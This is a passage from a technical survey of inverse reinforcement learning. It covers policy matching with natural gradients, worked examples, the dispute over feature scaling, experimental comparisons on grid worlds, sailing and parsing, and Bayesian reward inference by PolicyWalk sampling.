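∇J = 2 Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s) (π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s)) ∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θ

Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this vector from θ.

### The natural gradient

A plain gradient step follows the direction that reduces the loss fastest for a given size of change in the parameters. But the same set of policies can have many parametrisations. Measuring a feature in different units changes the gradient and therefore the sequence of policies the learner passes through. Some changes in the parameters also have no effect on the policy.

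Neu and Szepesvári therefore measured a step by how much it changes the policy, following Shun-ichi Amari's work on natural gradients. Let h be the function that takes θ to the list of all action probabilities π_θ(a|s), and let h′ be its matrix of derivatives, with one row for each state-action pair and one column for each parameter. For a small change Δ in the parameters,

‖h(θ + Δ) − h(θ)‖² ≈ ‖h′Δ‖² = ΔᵀGΔ, where G = h′ᵀh′

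The natural gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest among changes Δ with the same ΔᵀGΔ. We find it by maximising ∇J·Δ with ΔᵀGΔ held fixed. At the maximum, GΔ must be a multiple of ∇J, so if G had an inverse, Δ would be a multiple of G⁻¹∇J.

In IRL, G often has no inverse. With one reward per state, adding a constant to every reward raises all action values equally, so the Boltzmann policy does not change. If Δ is such a shift, h′Δ = 0 and so GΔ = 0.

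Theorem 1 of the 2007 paper shows that the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse G† can replace the inverse, provided that h is differentiable at θ and the loss is sufficiently regular. The pseudoinverse inverts G in the directions that change the policy and sends the others to zero. Because ∇J is h′ᵀ times the gradient of the loss with respect to the action probabilities, a direction that leaves the policy unchanged also leaves the loss unchanged, so the equation GΔ = ∇J always has a solution. If G is singular, the equation has infinitely many solutions and the pseudoinverse gives the shortest, as *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) explains for the general case.

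Pierrot, Perrin and Sigaud (2018), in *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework*, place several such methods in one scheme. Each minimises a linear approximation of the loss under a limit on ΔᵀMΔ, and they differ in M. The identity matrix gives plain gradient descent. A matrix of derivatives multiplied by its own transpose, as in G, gives what they call the classical Gauss–Newton method. They reserve "natural gradient" for Amari's original choice, the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher matrix measures changes in probabilities relative to their size, so a change from 1% to 2% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, whereas Neu and Szepesvári's distance counts them equally. Their distance also gives every state the same weight, including those the expert never visits, which the loss ignores.

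Pierrot and colleagues also describe damping, an alternative to the pseudoinverse that adds a small multiple of the identity, λI, to the matrix so that it always has an inverse. However, damping makes the step depend on the parametrisation again, and a large λ turns the method back into plain gradient descent.

### The algorithm

The whole method, for demonstrations from a known environment, is as follows:

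1. Count how often the expert visits each state and which actions it takes there. Choose β, a step size α and initial parameters θ.
2. Solve the MDP for the reward r_θ to obtain Q*_θ and an optimal policy.
3. Compute the Boltzmann policy π_θ from Q*_θ.
4. Evaluate the optimal policy once for each parameter, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward, to obtain ψ.
5. Use the chain rule to compute h′ and ∇J.
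6. Form G = h′ᵀh′ and update the parameters: θ ← θ − αG†∇J.
7. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the loss no longer falls.

The plain version omits G and subtracts α∇J. A third version uses RPROP, which adapts the step size of each parameter separately. Neu and Szepesvári tested all three against Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a grid world, and also tested the natural-gradient version on a sailing problem.

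### The two-state example

With parameters θ = (r_A, r_B) = (0, 0), β = 1 and α = 1, the learner chooses each action with probability 1/2. For the expert that moves to B and stays there, the squared difference in both states is 0.25 for each of the two actions, so the loss is 0.5 regardless of how much time the expert spends in each state.

With ties broken uniformly, ψ for going to B minus ψ for going to A is (−0.9, 0.9) in both states. By the chain rule, the derivative of p is this difference times p(1 − p) = 0.25, which is (−0.225, 0.225). The loss is 2(1 − p)², and its derivative with respect to p is −2 at p = 0.5. The gradient of the loss is (0.45, −0.45), and a plain step gives the rewards (−0.45, 0.45). The probability of going to B rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.19.

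For the natural gradient, h′ has four rows, one for each action in each state. Each row is (−0.225, 0.225) or its negative, so

G = 0.2025 × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

G maps (1, 1) to zero, because adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and it multiplies (1, −1) by 0.405. The gradient points along (1, −1), so the pseudoinverse divides it by 0.405 and gives (1.11, −1.11). After one step the rewards are (−1.11, 1.11), the probability of going to B is 0.88 and the loss is 0.03. If p were linear in the rewards, the step would have taken p exactly to 1.

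| Step | Loss, plain gradient | Loss, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.068 | 0.0005 |

The plain gradient needs seven steps to get as far as the natural gradient gets in one. Its steps shrink as p approaches 1, because the policy then responds less to changes in the rewards. The natural gradient compensates by making larger changes to the rewards. Both gradients point in the same direction here, so a larger step size would have given the plain gradient the same first step.

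The directions differ once the features have different scales. Suppose the designer records B's feature in units that make it ten times smaller, so that r_B = 0.1θ_B. The first plain-gradient step then reduces the loss only to 0.32, instead of 0.19. The natural-gradient step still reduces it to 0.03 and produces the same policy as before.

But the rewards behind that policy change from (−1.11, 1.11) to (−2.20, 0.02). The gap between them is 2.22 in both cases, but the pseudoinverse takes the shortest step in the parameters, and which step is shortest depends on their units. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022) prove the general result in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*. When parameters are redundant, the direction in which the model moves does not change under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, but the direction in parameter space may. They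 argue that only the model's direction matters, since performance depends on the model. That is right for apprenticeship learning, but anyone who wants the expert's reward gets an answer that depends partly on the choice of units.

### Where gradient descent can go wrong

The loss is not convex, so gradient descent may stop at a local minimum or stall on a plateau. The two-state example has a plateau. If the algorithm starts with rewards (5, −5), the learner goes to B with probability about 0.0001, and the loss is almost 2, its maximum. The slope there is so small that a plain gradient step changes each reward by only 0.0004.

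The natural gradient has the opposite problem of taking too large a step. G is nearly zero there, so the first step changes each reward by about 4,500. In this example the step happens to go in the right direction, and the learner copies the expert from then on. With several parameters and a curved surface, such a large step could end far from a good solution.

Neu and Szepesvári's theorems describe the direction of a step but do not guarantee convergence. Thomas (2014), in *GeNGA*, extended natural gradient methods to matrices that may be singular and showed that both the original and the extended method can diverge in standard settings. Choi and Kim found that policy matching performed much worse with natural gradients than with plain ones on larger problems. On 24 × 24 grids with 144 reward weights, the learned policy's value fell short of the expert's by 8.97 on average with natural gradients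 and by 0.67 with plain ones. Choi and Kim suggest that measuring steps by G may work poorly when the reward has many parameters. Overlong steps could also be the cause, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

Neu and Szepesvári remarked in 2008 that the problem is convex and has an equivalent quadratic program if the expert's policy is deterministic and the demonstrations cover every state. Arora and Doshi repeat the point and add that missing states particularly weaken methods that match policies. But the remark cannot apply to the loss that the gradient algorithm minimises. The two-state example meets both conditions, yet its loss flattens out when the rewards are badly wrong, and a convex function cannot flatten out above its minimum.

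A common precaution is to run the algorithm from several random starting points and keep the best result, as Li and colleagues do. Replacing squared error with the likelihood of the expert's actions does not generally make the problem convex either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for agents that receive a bonus for randomness. In their setting, the likelihood problem is equivalent to a convex one when transitions are deterministic, but this equivalence does not hold for a finite set of demonstrations when transitions are random.

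### What the method requires

Like Ng and Russell's first linear program, the method needs the transition probabilities, which it uses to compute Q* and its derivative. The learner must also observe the states. Neu and Szepesvári say that sufficiently rich features of the state might be enough, but that the method will not work if the features leave out too much. They leave open whether the method would work with the approximate action values that large problems require.

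The main computational burden is solving the MDP again after every update. Neu and Szepesvári proposed running the planner and the reward updates side by side, since by their Lipschitz result a small change in θ changes Q* only slightly. Choi and Kim save time by checking, after each update, whether the new reward satisfies Ng and Russell's optimality condition for a policy they have already found. If it does, that policy is still optimal and they can reuse its derivatives. In the two-state example, the first step makes B more valuable than A, and no later step requires new planning.

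In many larger problems, the learner cannot compute exact action values and can only train a parameterized policy to do well under the current reward. Sevriukov, Barabanova and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, differentiate through this training. A change in the reward moves the trained policy by an amount that depends on the curvature of the training objective, so the gradient involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. They prove that this matrix is proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix if training has fully converged and the policy family contains the solution.

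This Fisher matrix resembles G, but it determines how the policy responds to the reward parameters, whereas G determines how far to move them. For a policy with 10,000 parameters it has 100 million entries, so Sevriukov and colleagues store a compressed version whose size is proportional to the number of parameters. On two small control problems, their policies were competitive with those of a method that updates the reward after every step of policy improvement. Their algorithm still has to train the policy nearly to convergence before each reward update, because the gradient formula holds only at the optimum.

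## How feature matching and policy matching compare

Neu and Szepesvári developed policy matching after concluding that feature matching implicitly assumes the designer knows the right scale for every feature. This weakness is real but narrower than they claimed, and policy matching has a similar one. In experiments published between 2007 and 2012, neither approach consistently outperformed the other.

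### The rescaling argument

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's has a value within ε of the expert's. Neu and Szepesvári reply that this holds only if the features have the same scale in the algorithm as in the true reward.

Neu and Szepesvári's example has two features, each with a true weight of √2/2, or about 0.71. The expert's feature expectations are (0, m), where m is positive, and the learner's are (−ε, m). The text of the 2007 paper gives the learner's second entry as 0, but this must be a mistake, because the calculation uses m, and with 0 the two policies' feature expectations would be more than ε apart.

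Now multiply the features by λ₁ and λ₂ and leave the weights as they are. The values of the two policies become

V(expert) = 0.71 λ₂m

V(learner) = 0.71 (λ₂m − λ₁ε)

and their ratio is

V(learner) / V(expert) = 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)(ε/m)

Neu and Szepesvári consider it natural to require that this ratio stay above some positive number, preferably one close to 1 − ε, for every scaling. But the ratio falls without limit as λ₁ grows relative to λ₂. With m = 10 and ε = 0.1, the ratio is 0.99 in the original units. If λ₁ is 1,000 and λ₂ is 1, the expert's policy has a value of 7.1 and the learner's has a value of −63.6, so the ratio is −9.

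A ratio of values is a questionable measure because it depends on where each feature's zero lies. If both policies collected one more unit of the first feature in total, the expert would still lead by 70.7 after the rescaling, but the ratio would be 0.90 instead of −9. The ratio can also be just as bad without any rescaling, since it is −9 in the original units when m is 0.01 and ε is 0.1.

### How far the argument holds

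The example is consistent with the theorem. The weights stay at 0.71 while the features grow, so the rescaling changes the reward. In the units in which the learner matched the expert, the new reward has weights of 707 and 0.71. Abbeel and Ng assume weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the result for weight vectors of length at most 1. This condition is sufficient for the proof, and the original weights in the example satisfy it. For longer vectors, the same proof limits the loss to ε times their length, which here is 0.1 × 707 = 70.7, exactly the loss in the example.

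Dividing the reward by 707 would satisfy the theorem's conditions without changing which policies are optimal. The learner's loss would then be 0.1, which is within the limit, but the expert's policy would have a value of only 0.01. So the guarantee always holds for a suitably scaled reward, but it can be too loose to be useful. The same tolerance cannot suit two features if one matters a thousand times more than the other.

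A designer who suspects this can lower ε, but doing so raises Abbeel and Ng's bounds on the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations. Both bounds grow at least as fast as 1/ε². Keeping the loss at 0.1 with weights of length 707 requires an ε 707 times smaller, which raises each bound by a factor of about 500,000 or more.

The problem disappears if the learner matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as one way to define successful imitation. Any linear change of the features changes both sets of expectations in the same way, so they stay equal, and the two policies still have equal values.

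In practice the learner has only an estimate of the expert's feature expectations. In *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Boularias and Chaib-draa studied demonstrations that cover a small part of a large state space, and found that the quality of the learned policy is highly sensitive to errors in this estimate. If no policy can achieve the estimated values, the learner has to aim for the nearest achievable ones, and which are nearest depends on the units used for each feature.

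Policy matching avoids this difficulty because it compares action probabilities, which have no units. If a designer multiplies a feature by ten, the learner can divide its weight by ten and obtain the same reward, so the lowest achievable loss does not change. The units affect only how the learner searches for that minimum, and natural gradients largely remove this effect. In their later paper on parsers, Neu and Szepesvári extend the warning about scale to MWAL and maximum margin planning, but not to the maximum-entropy method, which compares probability distributions over whole paths.

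### The grid-world tests

Neu and Szepesvári tested both approaches on 10 × 10 grids. The agent could move in four directions, and each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, with random weights between −1 and 1. In most tests the learner received ten trajectories of 100 steps from the optimal policy. Neu and Szepesvári compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with policy matching using natural gradients, plain gradients and RPROP. They also tried the projection algorithm but left out its results because they found it less reliable and less data-efficient.

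The table gives the mean error for each method, with the deviation in brackets. The error is the policy-matching loss J between the expert's policy and the optimal policy for the inferred reward. If both policies are deterministic, an error of 0.02 means that they differ in states that together account for 1% of the expert's time.

| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
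|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, natural gradients | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| Policy matching, plain gradients | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Policy matching, RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Max margin | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

Neu and Szepesvári transformed the features by multiplying them by a random matrix, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features. They perturbed the features by adding random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum value, so the features could no longer express the true reward exactly.

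All three versions of policy matching had a lower mean error than the max-margin algorithm with every set of features. But the error measure is the loss that policy matching minimises, so a policy that reached the goal by a different and equally good route would count as wrong. Neu and Szepesvári knew the true weights but did not report how much reward any policy earned, which is what Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns. They did favour the max-margin algorithm in one respect, by scoring it on the best policy it found in 100 rounds.

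They conclude that the transformation hurt the max-margin algorithm badly, but the averages in the table are weak evidence for this. The algorithm's error rose by 0.023, but even an average over 25 runs would have a standard error of about 0.03, given the deviation of 0.148 for the original features. The error with natural gradients fell from 0.0051 to zero, although in theory a linear change of features should not affect them. Gaps of this size between columns may therefore come from different samples or starting points.

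The perturbed features had a larger effect. The max-margin policy differed from the expert's in states where the expert spent about 12% of its time, compared with less than 1% for natural gradients. Plain gradients also did badly with these features, though they minimise the same loss over the same rewards as natural gradients. Much of the variation in the table therefore reflects how well each method searches rather than which criterion it uses.

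Plain gradients did best with few demonstrations and natural gradients did best with many, though RPROP and the max-margin algorithm caught up at the largest sample sizes. The differences were not large.

Choi and Kim later measured how much value each method lost under the true reward. They used ten trajectories of 50 steps and six combinations of grid size and number of weights. The table gives the lowest and highest average loss across the six combinations.

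| Method | Lowest loss | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, plain gradients | 0.15 | 1.91 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.33 | 2.91 |
| Policy matching, natural gradients | 1.08 | 12.84 |
| Maximum margin planning | 8.87 | 16.32 |

Policy matching did better with plain gradients than with natural gradients in all six cases, and better than the maximum-entropy method in five. This supports policy matching as a criterion but not the natural gradient as a way of optimising it. Choi and Kim did not test Abbeel and Ng's algorithms, so their results do not settle the original dispute. They attribute the poor results of maximum margin planning to the small amount of data. Its weights were still closer to the true ones in every case than those from either version of policy matching. However, these distances depend on the arbitrary scale of the weights.

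### The sailing problem

The other test in 2007 was a sailing problem that Robert Vanderbei published in 1996. A boat has to cross a grid of waypoints as quickly as possible while the wind changes at random. At each waypoint it can head for any of the eight neighbouring ones. Five features describe the boat's direction relative to the wind, and a sixth records the delay when it changes tack. The direction weights are −1 for sailing away from the wind, −2, −3 and −4 for courses progressively closer to it, and −100,000 for sailing straight into it, which in effect forbids that course. The weight for the delay is −3.

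This reward is a realistic case of the rescaling problem, because one weight is 25,000 times as large as the next. To satisfy Abbeel and Ng's condition, the designer has to divide every weight by about 100,000. The expert's average return then shrinks from −11.76 to about −0.0001. A learner that matched this return to within 0.01 could still fall 1,000 below the expert in the original units.

In a sailing task on a 4 × 4 lake, Neu and Szepesvári counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the optimal one. Over five runs, policies learned with natural gradients had considerably fewer of these errors on average than those learned with the max-margin algorithm. But in this measure, a slightly slow course counts as much as a turn into the wind.

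Ratia and colleagues repeated the sailing test in 2012 and measured the return as well as the agreement. They compared policy matching with MWAL and with maximum-likelihood IRL, which searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The learner received 5,120 demonstrations, and each figure is an average over ten runs.

All three methods require the features that each action leads to under the current optimal policy. Ratia and colleagues calculated these by iteration, by a single step of that iteration, or with a matrix inverse. Each cell of the table gives the average return and then the share of states in which the policy agreed with the expert's.

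| Method | Iteration | Matrix inverse | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 (93.87%) | −11.76 (93.91%) | −11.76 (94.53%) |
| Policy matching | −1,630.48 (90.90%) | −2,035.15 (91.05%) | −416.44 (93.91%) |
| MWAL | −15,440.31 (83.87%) | −395.45 (85.43%) | −16,814.30 (86.29%) |

With iteration, policy matching agreed with the expert in about 91% of states but had a return of −1,630, compared with the expert's −11.76. Ratia and colleagues found that most of the loss came from a few wrong actions that sent the boat into the wind. Each such leg carries a penalty of 100,000, so one such leg in 62 voyages is enough to produce this average if we ignore discounting.

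Agreement with the expert predicted the return poorly. Policy matching with one step and maximum likelihood with the matrix inverse both agreed with the expert in 93.91% of states, but policy matching had a return of −416 and maximum likelihood had −11.76. MWAL with the matrix inverse agreed in only 85% of states, yet its return of −395 was slightly better than that of policy matching.

The MWAL figures need some caution because iteration and the matrix inverse solve the same equation but led to returns of −15,440 and −395. Ratia and colleagues say this difference requires further investigation. When rare actions lower the return this much, a few of them can dominate an average over ten runs. Maximum likelihood did best in the test, but the results do not reliably rank the other two.

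The differences were much smaller on two grid worlds that Ratia and colleagues designed. They argue that many grid worlds with random rewards are too easy, because an algorithm can do well just by finding the goal. In the first of their grid worlds, the agent had to walk along a narrow passage beside a pit. With the full derivatives, all three methods earned more than 0.95, compared with 0.996 for the expert. Policy matching and MWAL sometimes stopped at poor local solutions in which the agent fell into the pit or took too long to climb out. In the second, the agent had to follow paths to a goal, and all three methods came close to the expert's 0.936.

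### What agreement guarantees

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), worked out how much reward a learner can lose when it copies most of the expert's choices. Consider a task with H steps and a reward between 0 and R_max at each step. Suppose that, at every step, the expert has a probability of at most ε of being in a state where the learner would act differently. Then

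V(learner) ≥ V(expert) − εH²R_max

To prove this, we add up the probabilities over the H steps. At most a fraction εH of the expert's runs enter a state where the two policies differ. All other runs are equally likely under both policies. The expert earns at most HR_max in each of the affected runs, so the learner can lose at most εH × HR_max.

This bound requires the learner to match the expert's action probabilities wherever the two agree. Syed and Schapire also consider a learner that always picks the same action in a given state and fails to predict the expert's action with probability ε. Its loss is at most 2√ε H²R_max for any expert. If the expert is optimal, the loss is also at most 4εH³R_max, which is smaller when ε is small enough. Imitating a good expert can therefore take fewer demonstrations.

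The loss in all these bounds grows with R_max. For a voyage of ten legs with costs of up to 100,000, the first bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if ε is below one in ten million, and an agreement of 91% guarantees practically nothing.

Policy matching also has a scale problem. Just as matching features requires knowing how much an error in each feature matters, matching actions requires knowing how much reward a wrong action can lose. Neu and Szepesvári's loss does not account for this lost reward. For two deterministic policies, half of their loss is the share of the expert's time spent in states where the policies differ, so Syed and Schapire's result applies to it directly.

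### One update rule for five methods

In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári write feature matching and policy matching as versions of one procedure. Each method repeatedly updates its reward weights θ by the rule

θ ← g(g⁻¹(θ) + αΔ)

where α is the step size, Δ is the direction of the update and g is called the link function. If g(x) = x, the rule adds αΔ to the weights. If g(x) = exp(x), it multiplies each weight by the exponential of its entry in αΔ, so positive weights stay positive.

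| Method | Direction Δ | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | μ_E − μ(π_θ) − θ | Additive |
| MWAL | μ_E − μ(π_θ) | Multiplicative |
| Maximum margin planning | μ_E − μ(π′) − λθ | Additive |
| Maximum entropy | μ_E − μ(P_θ) | Additive |
| Policy matching | Σ_{s,a} ρ_E(s) (π_E(a\|s) − π_θ(a\|s)) ∂π_θ(a\|s)/∂θ | Additive |

In the rows for projection and MWAL, π_θ is the optimal policy for the current weights, while for policy matching it is the Boltzmann policy. π′ is the policy that loss-augmented planning finds. P_θ is a distribution over whole paths that gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

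The projection algorithm fits the rule because its weights are the vector from the running point m to μ_E. When m moves a fraction α of the way to the new policy's feature expectations, the weights become (1 − α)θ + α(μ_E − μ(π_θ)), which is what the rule gives. Maximum margin planning has the same update if the designer drops the loss, sets λ to 1 and uses the projection algorithm's step sizes.

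The first four methods all raise the weight of a feature when the expert collects more of it than some other behaviour does. They differ in the choice of that behaviour and in how they limit the weights. Because they compare only feature totals, an excess of a feature in one part of a run can cancel a shortfall in another. Policy matching counts every difference in action probabilities separately, so such errors cannot cancel in its loss.

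Choi and Kim later proposed another framework that covers Ng and Russell's third algorithm, MWAL, policy matching, maximum entropy and a version of maximum margin planning without the loss. They treated each method as a search for the most probable reward given the demonstrations. In this framework, the methods differ in how they score a reward's fit to the data and in the prior probabilities they assign to rewards.

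### Training a parser

Neu and Szepesvári used their unified rule to train parsers, which are programs that divide a sentence into nested phrases. The demonstrations came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences with parse trees drawn by human annotators. They treated parsing as an MDP in which each state is a partly built tree and each action applies one grammar rule to one phrase. The reward for an action is the rule's score, so the optimal policy builds the tree with the highest total score.

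One of their examples is the sentence "It was love at first sight". After separating "It" from the rest, the parser can divide the remainder into the verb "was" and the noun phrase "love at first sight", or into "was love" and "at first sight". Each grammar rule has its own feature, so a parser's feature expectations are the average number of times it uses each rule.

The main tests used 3,392 adjustable weights and sentences of up to 15 words. The baseline parser scored each rule by how often it occurred in the training trees. The comparison also included the perceptron, which is maximum margin planning without the loss or the penalty. The table gives F1, a percentage that combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds. All methods except the baseline used a penalty on large weights.

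| Method | F1, single test set | Reduction in error | F1, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.47 | – | 86.12 |
| Perceptron | 86.73 | 14.6% | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 87.02 | 16.4% | 86.09 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.69 | 20.7% | 88.16 |
| Maximum margin planning | 88.11 | 23.4% | 87.91 |
| Policy matching | 88.58 | 26.5% | 88.46 |

On the single test set, policy matching cut the baseline's errors by 26.46%, and maximum entropy cut them by 20.73%. Neu and Szepesvári then ran a ten-fold cross-validation, training each method ten times and testing it on a different held-out tenth of the data each time. They found no statistically significant difference among policy matching, maximum entropy and maximum margin planning. Without the penalty, maximum margin planning scored highest of the three (88.45) and policy matching lowest (88.26). All three were significantly better than the perceptron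 and MWAL. Neu and Szepesvári warn that testing on a single set, the usual practice in the field, can lead to false conclusions.

Of the three leading methods, maximum margin planning was the fastest to train, taking about 8 hours for a hundred passes through the training data. Policy matching took about 10% longer, and maximum entropy took 13 hours.

The projection algorithm reached an F1 of only 76.81, well below the baseline. However, Neu and Szepesvári tested an incomplete version of the 2004 method. They wanted a parser that always gives the same tree for a sentence, so they left out the final step, which mixes several policies, and instead chose a single set of weights by its performance on separate data. Matching the annotators' average rule counts may also be the wrong aim, since a parser can use every rule as often as they do but in the wrong sentences.

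The parser results provide little evidence for or against the rescaling argument. Each feature counts the uses of one rule, so the features have a natural common scale, and Neu and Szepesvári note that scale is less of a problem in parsing.

### Choosing between the approaches

The designer's knowledge of the task is probably a better guide than these rankings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare guarantees for IRL and behavioural cloning. Leaving computation aside, they find IRL preferable when a reward with few parameters explains the expert's behaviour but the policy is hard to write down, and cloning preferable when the policy has a simple form that no reward in the chosen class produces. Policy matching counts as IRL in this comparison.

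The table below summarises what each approach assumes, optimises and guarantees. In the last row, ε is the learner's error rate in predicting the expert's actions.

| Approach | Assumes | Optimises | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin and projection algorithms | A linear reward, with small weights in the chosen units | Distance between feature expectations | A mixture of policies with a value within ε of the expert's, after a limited number of rounds |
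| MWAL and LPAL | A linear reward and the sign of each weight | The learner's smallest lead over the expert on any feature | A value at least about as high as the expert's, and higher if some policy beats the expert on every feature |
| Maximum margin planning | A reward under which the demonstrations clearly outscore the alternatives | Violations of the margin, plus a penalty on large weights | A convex problem, and an average loss per map that tends to zero if some weights satisfy every margin |
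| Maximum entropy | Path probabilities that grow exponentially with total reward | Likelihood of the demonstrated paths | A convex problem whose solution matches the demonstrated feature expectations |
| Policy matching | A near-optimal expert and a suitable family of rewards | Squared differences in action probabilities, weighted by the expert's visits | No bound on lost reward from the algorithm itself |
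| Behavioural cloning | A family of policies that can imitate the expert | Accuracy in predicting the expert's actions | A loss of at most 2√ε H²R_max |

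## Bayesian, maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood methods

The algorithms described so far choose among rewards using a margin, a penalty on large weights or a loss that the designer sets. The learner can instead use a model that gives the probability of each expert action under each candidate reward, and prefer the rewards that make the recorded actions probable. The zero reward makes every action equally likely, so it fits purposeful behaviour poorly. A mistake by the expert lowers the probability of the true reward but does not rule it out.

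### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward function R as an unknown quantity with a prior distribution P(R). They assume that the expert tries to maximise R, follows the same policy throughout, and takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is computed for R. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's skill and plays the role that β has in policy matching. For recorded pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (s_k, a_k), Bayes' rule gives

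P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) Π_i [ exp(αQ*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s_i, b)) ]

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a distribution over rewards, called the posterior, instead of a single reward. In the two-state example, let α = 1 and let the prior be uniform over rewards between −1 and 1 for each state. Before any demonstration, the probability that the expert values B more than A is 50%. It rises to 64% after one observed choice of B and 99% after ten. The average reward under the posterior is then about (−0.62, 0.62). A wider prior would make these averages larger in magnitude, so the scale still depends on the designer's choice of prior.

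The prior also encodes knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a Gaussian or Laplacian one when most states probably have negligible rewards, and a beta distribution with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals. Apart from an additive constant, the logarithm of the Laplacian prior is a negative multiple of Σ|R(s)|, the penalty in Ng and Russell's first linear program.

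Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior when the expert is optimal and its policy fully known. This is only loosely true, because they treat the denominator in the formula above as a constant, although it depends on R. Without the denominator, a reward seems probable merely because it makes Q* large. If the expert stays in B once, the rewards (1, 1) give Q* = 10 and the rewards (−1, 0) give Q* = 0, so the first pair seems far more probable, though it gives the expert no reason to choose B. With the denominator, the observed choice has probability 0.5 under the first pair and 0.71 under the second. The correspondence with Ng and Russell holds approximately for two actions and a small α, because the logarithm of the full likelihood then rises in proportion to the gap in Q between the actions.

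A learner that must act needs one policy, and once it has the posterior it can get one by planning only for the posterior mean reward. The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value.

However, the posterior contains more information than its average. In the three-state example, where the expert goes from A to B and stays, A and C have the same average reward, and Ng and Russell's program also gave them equal rewards. But the posterior puts half its probability on rewards that rank A above C and half on rewards that rank C above A, so it shows uncertainty about which state is better.

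### Sampling from the posterior

The posterior has no simple formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. It moves through a grid of possible rewards with spacing δ, spending more time at the more probable ones.

1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring vector R′ at random and compute the action values of π under R′.
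3. If some action now beats the one π prescribes, update the policy, starting from π.
4. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′)/P(R)), where P is the posterior, and otherwise stay at R.
5. Return to step 2, and average the rewards visited.

The learner uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so it doesn't have to compute their normalizing constant. Step 3 saves computation because a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged or nearly unchanged.

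Their main theoretical result is that, for N states and a uniform prior, the chain comes within ε of the posterior after on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps, provided that no reward is larger than about 1/N. Ramachandran and Amir call this condition harmless because rescaling a reward does not change the optimal policy. But Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rescaling does change the likelihood. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1/100, two action values can differ by at most 0.2. At α = 1, the best action is then at most 1.22 times as likely as the worst, so the expert in the model acts almost at random. Lopes and colleagues find that if the rewards cannot be rescaled, the bound grows to roughly N⁶e^{2N} log(1/ε). For a 5 × 5 grid, the factor e^{2N} alone is about 5 × 10²¹.

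Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of expert. One had learned its policy by trial and error but stopped short of the optimum, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the true reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes an optimal expert, so much of this advantage may come from modelling the expert's mistakes rather than from averaging over rewards. In a further test on adventure games, a prior that assumed similar states tend to have related rewards did better than uniform and Gaussian priors.

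Computation has remained the main obstacle to Bayesian IRL. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* noted in 2022 that it had worked only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) samples action values and derives the reward from them, which takes much less computation than planning for each sampled reward. The method scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems and handles continuous states.

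The learner can also use a posterior to choose what to ask the expert. In the active method of Lopes and colleagues, the learner computes a policy for each sampled reward and asks the expert what to do in the state where these policies differ most. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed in most of their simulations. The method cannot remove every ambiguity, since an expert that never errs would answer "go to B" in all three states of the example and reveal nothing about A and C. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also aim to choose which demonstrations to request, because human demonstrations are costly.

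### The maximum-entropy distribution over paths

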